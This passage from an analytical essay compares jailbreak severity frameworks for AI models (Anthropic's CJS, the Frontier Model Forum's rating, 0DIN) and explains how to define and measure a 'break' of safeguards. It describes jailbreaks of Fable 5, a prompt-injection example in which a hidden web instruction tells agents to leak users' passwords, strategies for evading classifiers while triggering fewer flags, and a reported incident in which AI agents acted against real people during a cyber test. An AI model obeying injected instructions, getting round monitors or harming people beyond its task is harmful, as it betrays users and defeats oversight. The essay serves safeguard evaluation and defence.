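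A yes-or-no test would not have settled the dispute either. If any jailbreak counted as a break, Fable 5 was already broken when it was released. CNAS points out that Anthropic's own model card reported a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, which developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to tasks in which the model acts over many turns. FAR.AI later searched for universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 and found none, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but such a search can miss a narrow jailbreak.

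Anthropic also argued that the bypass had given attackers nothing new. Resilient Cyber reports that in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the same demonstrations of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the verification Resilient Cyber mentions covered the new classifier, not this comparison. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics.

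Even if the comparison is correct, it covers only the vulnerabilities in the demonstrations. A weaker model may find the same easy flaws, but Fable 5, with the same prompt, could also find flaws that no other model can. To rule this out, someone would have to test the technique on tasks that only Fable 5 or Mythos can do.

After the release resumed, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but considers finding easier ones mainly useful to defenders. It still blocks many requests to find the easier ones as a "safety margin", so a prompt can get past the classifiers without producing anything that Anthropic considers very dangerous.

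The list, however, classes the development of exploits, meaning working attacks on a vulnerability, as high-risk without comparing Fable 5 with other models. Amazon's researchers allegedly also got exploit code. If they did, that was a jailbreak by Anthropic's own list, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models shows how much the jailbreak helped an attacker, not whether the safeguards failed.

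### Four scores and five levels

Anthropic's draft framework, published with the list in July 2026, is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
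| Breadth of gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works from one prompt on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is the uplift over whatever the attacker could already use, including scanners and public attack tools. It is lower when the model produces many outputs and only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Ease of weaponization depends instead on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models.

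Graders start with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and they stop. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would be well above zero, so the scoring would continue. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would keep the total down. But graders could still raise the level, because a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of the stated reasons for doing so.

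If a model finds Log4Shell today after a jailbreak, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, however easy it is to use or find, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. SecurityBrief UK gives two of Anthropic's other examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce the kind of database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

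Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one below. On such a scale, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(a · b · c · d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

A score of zero then means "multiply by one", so a jailbreak that gave no capability gain could still reach a high total through the other three axes. The rule that scoring stops at zero capability gain prevents this. Above zero, the axes can still offset one another. If a jailbreak scores one point lower on capability gain and one point higher on discoverability, its total stays the same, although it gives less help to more people.

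### A work factor for each level

When jailbreaks are graded by severity, a model has a work factor for each grade. The events should be "CJS-1 or higher", "CJS-2 or higher" and so on, so that each event includes all the higher ones and the ordering rule applies.

In an invented example, testers spend 3,000 hours on a model and report 60 jailbreaks at CJS-1, 12 at CJS-2, three at CJS-3 and none at CJS-4. A year later, another company releases a model that does much of the same work without safeguards. When graders reassess the old reports against this new baseline, 50 of the CJS-1 jailbreaks drop to CJS-0, nine of the CJS-2 ones to CJS-1, and two of the CJS-3 ones to CJS-2.

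| Event | Hours per jailbreak, first grading | Hours per jailbreak, second grading |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 or higher | 40 | 120 |
| CJS-2 or higher | 200 | 500 |
| CJS-3 or higher | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| CJS-4 | None found in 3,000 | None found in 3,000 |

Every work factor the testers could measure has at least doubled, but nobody has improved the safeguards. Attackers are better off than before because they can now use the other model, though a reader who saw only the two sets of figures would probably conclude that they are worse off. A work factor for a graded event therefore needs the date of the grading and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison.

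There are good reasons to let the baseline move. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry association of AI developers, notes that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. If the baseline stayed fixed, developers would eventually treat routine security work as a severe break. And if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, fixing one model does little to stop them.

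That last argument works for a developer acting alone but can fail for several developers together. Suppose two models have the same rare skill and anyone can jailbreak both. If graders count each jailbroken model as an available alternative to the other, both jailbreaks have zero capability gain. Neither developer then has an urgent reason to act, even though attackers would lose the skill if both acted.

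The framework's score also combines what the attacker achieves (capability gain and breadth) with how much effort it takes (ease of weaponization and discoverability). A jailbreak that takes months to find therefore gets a lower score than an equally powerful one that takes minutes. This makes "the work factor for a CJS-3 jailbreak" partly circular, since some powerful jailbreaks fall short of CJS-3 only because they take so much work. A work factor claim would be clearer if it defined the break by capability gain and breadth alone and reported the effort in hours or dollars.

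Discoverability is also a problem because it combines effort with secrecy. If a trusted researcher finds a jailbreak in ten minutes and tells only the developer, its secrecy suggests a score of zero. But an attacker could find it just as quickly, and the framework gives the full score to a technique that easy to find. A prompt like "fix this code" meets both descriptions. The score also rises when somebody publishes a technique, even though neither the model nor the technique has changed.

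### Who assigns the grade

The strongest objections concern the graders. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rubrics they don't publish. Developers advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute the severity of the findings, and that one company's most serious category may hardly matter to another.

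Their evidence comes largely from their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Such a jailbreak would qualify as a break under almost any definition, but a count based on the reports a company acknowledges would not include it.

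Secrecy makes the grades hard to check. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Outsiders therefore can't count the breaks at each level or calculate how much work they took. Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

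Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing such an agreement, publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and tell other affected companies. Quartz reports that Anthropic also promised designated government partners more early access to future models that matter for national security.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS framework but would add an appeals process, in which an independent expert would assess disputed reports against a published rubric. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in public statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade all reports and inform every affected developer at once. This would help in the example of the two equally skilled models, because both companies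 would hear of the problem together. They would base the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and choose a response to match, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Testing the Amazon technique on other models would have provided independent evidence on Anthropic's main claim before the suspension rather than after it. But in June 2026 the government was a party to the dispute, so Anthropic might not have seen an assessment by government agencies as independent.

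Techzine sees the framework as an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry. Anthropic would presumably reply that it drafted the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, calls it an early draft and has asked for criticism. The ban on lowering a provisional level also limits how far a developer can play down a finding. But that ban applies only after the four axes have scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A developer that wants a low grade therefore needs only to persuade others that existing tools offer the same capability. Anthropic made that argument about the Amazon finding.

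### The comparison with software flaws

The framework follows the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber favors the analogy because jailbreaks, like software flaws, will never disappear entirely. If every model has some jailbreak, people need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

CVSS has a mixed record. Its base score describes how severe a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also says the US government has since stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS.

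Anthropic's framework partly answers this criticism because it scores how easily people can find and use a jailbreak, but it leaves out which systems the model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also thinks the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorized access, and not on the technique alone. However, a developer cannot know every system in which customers will use its model, so it can grade the technique long before anyone can grade the consequences.

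Another scoring system for software flaws, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. This is a well-defined event, so after 30 days anyone with data on exploitation can check how good the estimates were. No later observation can show in the same way that a jailbreak rated CJS-3 should have been rated CJS-2.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version and its rivals

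In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

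CNAS had proposed its own axes in June, and most of them correspond to those in the two industry frameworks:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth of gain | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort to use the jailbreak | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | None |
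| Effort to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of the interaction | None | None | Depth |

Including depth in a jailbreak's severity grade is useful for stating work factors. The UK AI Security Institute needed hours to break Fable 5 for single exchanges and days for longer tasks, and a grade without depth could count both as the same jailbreak.

The Forum rates each of its four axes from 0 to 3, and its ends are easier to check than Anthropic's. For capability scope, a 0 means that the jailbreak works for one action or target, and a 3 that it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned. For capability gain, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 means no improvement over existing models and tools, and a 3 means roughly the performance of the same model without safeguards. If A is the share of tasks an attacker can do with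 existing tools, J the share with the jailbroken model and U the share with the unrestricted model, one could express this as

gain = (J − A) / (U − A)

This formula illustrates how the scale behaves, but it is not the Forum's. With A = 20%, J = 60% and U = 80%, the gain is two thirds. If other tools improve until A = 60%, the gain falls to zero. If A is 20% but the unrestricted model can do only 25% of the tasks, a jailbreak that unlocks all of that 25% has a gain of 1, although it adds just five percentage points to what the attacker could already do. Anthropic's highest score avoids this problem because it requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.

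The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful. The rating means that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, should deal with it.

Other schemes define severity differently. The security organization OWASP is developing AIVSS, a system for scoring weaknesses in AI systems generally, including poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of that project, favors merging the jailbreak frameworks with AIVSS so that companies don't each end up with their own scale.

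0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that ignores existing tools altogether. It combines the share of vendors affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), the share of subjects on which the tactic works (RT) and the average quality of the answers (FD):

score = 10 × (0.25 · BV + 0.15 · BM + 0.3 · RT + 0.3 · FD)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95, and would score 8.4 if it affected every vendor and model.

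0DIN's formula rates a jailbreak as more severe for each additional model the same tactic works on. Techzine describes the Amazon prompt as generic enough to make weaker models find the same flaws, which would raise its score under that formula. But under Anthropic's framework, the same fact would mean that the jailbreak has no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

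## Which events matter for which kinds of misuse

A fixed rule for choosing which event counts as a break would avoid many of these disagreements. Cryptographers in effect always choose the weakest event. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers nothing new, which suggests the opposite rule of choosing the event closest to harm.

### The argument for the weakest event

Applied to models, the cryptographers' reasoning goes as follows:

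1. Anyone who can bring about a strong event can also bring about the weaker events it implies, so preventing the weak event prevents the strong one too.
2. Attacks improve, and nobody can reliably tell which weak breaks will become harmful, as the history of MD5 showed.
3. Designers can prevent the weakest event at an acceptable price.
4. A system should therefore count as secure only if even the weakest event is infeasible.

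The first premise holds whenever one event implies the other, but reliable uplift doesn't always imply a harmful answer, since attackers can also get uplift by combining permitted answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting how much forbidden information may leak through permitted answers, and finds that such limits make a model less useful.

The second premise is partly right. Attacks on language models improve, and adaptive ones have broken defenses that looked nearly perfect. But many weak breaks have not yet led to stronger ones. For example, hundreds of prompts got past Anthropic's second set of classifiers, but none led to a universal jailbreak. That may just mean nobody has worked on them for long enough, since the first forged certificate authority came four years after the first MD5 collision.

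The third premise fails. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and participants still got detailed answers to single questions. The weakest event takes almost no work on ordinary systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the systems tested gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of prompts without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. At these average rates, someone sending random prompts from the test gets an unsafe answer after about nine requests without a jailbreak and about five with one. If nearly every system breaks within a few requests, the weakest event can't show which system has better safeguards.

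A defender of the weakest event can reply that the rate of weak breaks is informative even if the work needed for one is not, because weak breaks are common enough to count accurately. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 10,000 test prompts, and its next version to 150. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Suppose also that testers find an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,000 hours in the old version and 1.5 in the new one. In 3,000 hours, they would find at most one 74% of the time in the old version and 56% of the time in the new one, so a single round of testing could easily miss the change.

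The reply is sound as long as the rates of the two kinds of break rise and fall together, but they may not. The MLCommons team expects that developers may increasingly set up their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers would then fall, even though an unfamiliar jailbreak might work as well as before. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a rising one is still a good reason to investigate.

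### The argument for the event closest to harm

The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. The purpose of safeguards is to prevent harm.
2. If a break leads to no harm, preventing it is not worth money or lost usefulness.
3. Events far from harm mislead people, because many breaks do no damage and some damage occurs without a break.
4. A claim should therefore state the work needed to cause the harm itself, or the nearest event that anyone can test.

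The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework is close to this position. According to Tom's Hardware, the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools doesn't score higher for being easy to use.

The second premise goes too far, because a harmless break can reveal a weakness that someone later uses to do harm. The larger problem is with the conclusion. For a biological weapon, the nearest event anyone can test is uplift, and the one large laboratory trial took more than a year and could not rule out a substantial effect. Developers mostly rely on question sets instead. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly reached the top scores on the published sets, including those that try to capture practical laboratory skills. These scores are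 an uncertain guide to real risk, because the tests leave out many complications of real work. Developers disclose so little about most of their other tests that outsiders can't judge how good those tests are.

Waiting for actual harm before counting a break would be worse. A year without an attack rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three attacks a year. There may also have been no attacks because nobody tried.

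Watching for an event that comes before a completed attack can leave time to respond. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak for a hypothetical AI assistant. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers need a long time to complete an attack. A developer who watches for universal jailbreaks and responds within a month would be in time, while one who watches only for completed attacks might not learn of the problem until people have been harmed.

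A better rule is to define a break as the weakest event that either causes the harm or is necessary for the attacker to cause it. This event depends on the kind of misuse.

### When one output or action is the harm

One abusive image of a real person, one leaked password or one deleted database is enough to do harm. For these kinds of misuse, the relevant event is at least one success in all the attempts an attacker can make.

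Suppose a company's AI agents browse the web for its customers. An attacker hides an instruction on a web page, telling any agent that reads it to send its user's password to a certain address. SecurityBrief UK describes such attacks, known as prompt injection, as a particular concern with agents that browse and take actions. If the instruction works on 0.1% of visits and agents visit the page 5,000 times, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The attacker gets five passwords on average from writing one page.

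Counting the wrong event can make an unsafe system look safe. A tester who counts only attacks that work on 75% of attempts would report no break, while an attack success rate of 0.1% would be accurate but sound negligible.

Agents can also do this kind of harm when nobody attacks them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in which agents acted against real people during a cyber test, although this was not part of their task. It happened in only a small number of runs, but the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. A work factor does not apply here because there was no attacker, but an average over all runs would have been as misleading as in the password example.

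### When volume is the harm

For spam and payment fraud, the event that matters is enough attempts succeeding to make the attack worthwhile. One spam message does almost no damage, and a bank can absorb one fraudulent payment.

Suppose that a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages and earns an average of 0.05 cents for each one that arrives. If they all arrived, the spammer would take in $500, so the spammer breaks even when 20% arrive. A filter that lets 30% through leaves the spammer with a profit of $50, while one that lets 10% through causes a loss of $50. The event to count as a break is therefore "at least 20% of the messages arrive".

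If a single delivered message counted as a break, both filters would fail, and the company might replace one that already makes spam unprofitable. Requiring one wording that nearly always gets through could lead the company to keep a filter that leaves spam profitable, because a spammer can make money by rotating a hundred wordings that each get through 30% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, do a similar calculation for a company deciding whether to use a classifier that resists attacks but makes more ordinary errors. Let A be the accuracy of the normal classifier, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy the company gives up for resistance. They assume that every attack on the normal classifier succeeds, and their formula gives the resistant one the same error rate on attacks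 as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the resistant classifier is worth using only if

z < A · p

If the original classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs come from attackers, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the resistant classifier has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

But fraud usually costs more than an honest mistake. Raff and colleagues point out that an ordinary borrower whose loan was approved in error may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money out of reach. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

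z < k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

With k = 20, the company could give up 16 percentage points. Raff and colleagues still advise most companies against resistant classifiers, partly because training them is expensive and other measures often stop the attack. Their method suits losses that add up, but it would be a poor guide to a rare error that is unacceptable even once.

### When any one working variant will do

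A malware writer needs only one version that gets past the detector, and can then send it to every target. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware writers control the whole input, as long as the program still works.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of new variants. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test variants privately, without alerting anybody, and needs 100 on average to find one that passes. The attacker then releases only that variant, which gets past every installation of the same detector until somebody updates it. All of the attacker's attacks succeed until then, though a buyer who reads "catches 99% of variants" may expect only one in a hundred to succeed.

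The event to count is therefore one variant that evades the detector and still works. If files that do nothing also counted, the stated work factor would be too low. It would be too high if testers allowed only small changes to an existing malicious file. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to such changes, since sophisticated ones already encrypt their code and vary how it unpacks itself.

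A detector can be useful even if the work factor for this event is low. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. These detectors can still catch known malware from less sophisticated attackers, or send suspicious files to the right experts.

### When the harm takes a long project

For a biological weapon, a universal jailbreak is the best substitute for uplift that testers can measure in days. Two invented models show what goes wrong with a weaker event. Suppose that an attacker's project needs 300 answers that the safeguards should block:

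| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A new jailbreak for each request, at 2 hours each | One universal jailbreak, which takes 7 hours to find |
| Work for one harmful answer | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Work for all 300 answers | 600 hours | 7 hours |

Model B is more than three times as hard to break as model A if a break means getting one harmful answer, but model A takes about 86 times as much work as model B if it means completing the project. A developer who measured only the work to get one harmful answer would release the wrong model, B, which makes the project much easier.

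Treating a universal jailbreak as the break can also mislead, because having one is neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift. But laboratory trials take too long to run on every new model.

### Success before being stopped

The calculations so far assume unlimited attempts. Providers can prevent this by closing accounts, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The event then changes from "the attacker succeeds" to "the attacker succeeds before being stopped". The second event requires the first, so it takes at least as much work.

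Suppose each attempt has a probability q of success and a probability d of triggering a flag, and that the two never happen together. If the provider closes the account at the first flag, the chance of success before that is

q / (q + d)

Suppose each attempt has a q = 1% chance of succeeding and a d = 10% chance of being flagged. If the provider bans the attacker at the first flag, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. If the provider waits for the tenth flag, the chance is 1 − (0.10 / 0.11)¹⁰, or about 61%. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 299 attempts.

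Attackers can open new accounts, which turns the ban into a cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. In the example, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average and triggers 10 flags. If an attempt costs 2 cents and a replacement account costs $20, the total is $2 + $200 = $202. Someone who counted only attempts would put the work factor at $2.

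Debenedetti and colleagues counted total queries and flagged queries for existing attacks on an image classifier, treating any query that received the original label as flagged. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. One attack needed 9,731 queries, of which 4,975 were flagged, while another needed 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged. The first attack takes about twice as much work as the second if all queries count equally, but only 1.3 times as much if only flagged queries count.

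Debenedetti and colleagues also designed attacks that trigger fewer flags. One reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. This attack saves the attacker money only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Because these costs differ between systems, they recommend reporting both counts.

A price per flag may still understate the strength of the defense. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries of a stealthy attack are enough to alert defenders. If the defenders then fix the weakness, buying more accounts won't help the attacker.

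The effectiveness of monitoring depends on the kind of misuse. If a system flags 1% of the harmful requests that get past its filters, someone who gets 300 such requests through will trigger at least one flag 95% of the time. Monitoring helps much less when a single output is enough to cause harm, because the ban comes after the damage, and it doesn't help at all against a malware author who tests variants on a private copy of the detector.

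Tests without defenders measure an easier event than breaking into a defended network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. But the network had no human defense team, and the model had none of its usual safeguards, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. The $168 is the price of breaking into an unguarded network with an unrestricted model. An attacker who had to get past safeguards and avoid detection would need at least as much work with the same model and methods. The Institute calls its results a floor, meaning a lower bound on what the models can do rather than on the work an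 attacker needs.

### How evaluators connect events to risk

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers and assumptions the requirement covers.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behavior out of the system, some keep attackers from using it at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
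3. Gather evidence that they work, with outside testers to produce or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A developer has to name a break event in the first step, but the AI Security Institute does not specify which one. The Institute addressed measures and thresholds in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced a paper by Clymer and colleagues.

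That paper presents a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases arguing that the model lacks the ability to do harm from those arguing that safeguards sufficiently limit what attackers can do with it. Break events matter for the second kind, which Clymer and colleagues present.

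A hypothetical developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of a dangerous project. Hired testers try to get them answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered in a given amount of time. Because the curve shows the time needed for any number of requests, the developer doesn't have to choose whether a break means getting one harmful answer or most of them.

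Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. The developer lets testers keep their accounts, tells them when they would have lost them, and adds the time needed to replace each one. A second team measures that time by getting new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester would have lost ten accounts and replacing each takes six hours, the developer adds 60 hours.

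The developer then estimates how much the extra time reduces the risk. Experts estimate how long people would persist with such a project and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, both without the model and with an unrestricted one. If r requests take r/Q days with an unrestricted model and getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

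In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some will have given up by then.

Models A and B show how this works. Suppose attackers work ten hours a day and make ten requests a day with an unrestricted model, which raises their chance of success by 0.02 percentage points a day. Of every 100 people who try, 80 give up after 40 days and 20 after 100 days. With model A, each request takes three hours instead of one, so 40 days' work gets the attacker only as far as 13.3 days would have with the unrestricted model. With model B, the attacker loses 0.7 days once. Suppose also that 0.10 of the 100 would succeed without any model:

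| | Successes per 100 attempts | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Model B | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Model A | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The added risk is the increase multiplied by the expected number of attempts per year and the damage per success. It takes a separate judgment to decide how low that risk must be, and therefore how large the work factor should be.

The safety case also includes a commitment to keep testing after release and to correct the deployment within a month if the risk is about to exceed the limit. A developer may not need the calculation in clear cases, such as when jailbreaking the model takes more time than its answers would save, because an attacker then has little reason to use it.

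Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and cautious estimates can make it produce false alarms. They also acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm or the harm follows within days. The method therefore suits the biological weapon example better than the leaked password example.

Few published tests cover as much as this one would. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model and leave gaps in their coverage of access controls and monitoring. The report recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

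### Completing a vague claim

"3,000 hours without a break", as people summarized Anthropic's first contest, names neither the attacker nor the event. A complete version would be:

> With 95% confidence, people who could send queries to the prototype would need at least 750 hours in total for a 50% chance of producing one report that answers all ten forbidden questions. This estimate is for people using their own skills and tools and competing for prizes of up to $15,000. An answer counts if Anthropic's automated judge gives it at least half the average score of a model without safeguards.

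The 750-hour figure comes from 3,242 hours, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of the effort. With no successes in that time, the average is unlikely to be below about 1,080 hours per success. At that average, and if all hours are equally productive, an even chance of a success takes 1,080 × ln 2, or about 750 hours.

The claim has to name the judge because, as Mu points out, judges define success differently. It should also mention the report that Anthropic excluded and the share of ordinary traffic that the prototype refused. The claim should give the event as "succeeds" if participants could keep their accounts no matter how often the classifiers blocked them.

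This version is relevant to a long project. Someone worried about a single answer needs another figure from the same contest. Over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question in half the detail, so Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours works out to less than about 160 hours per report.
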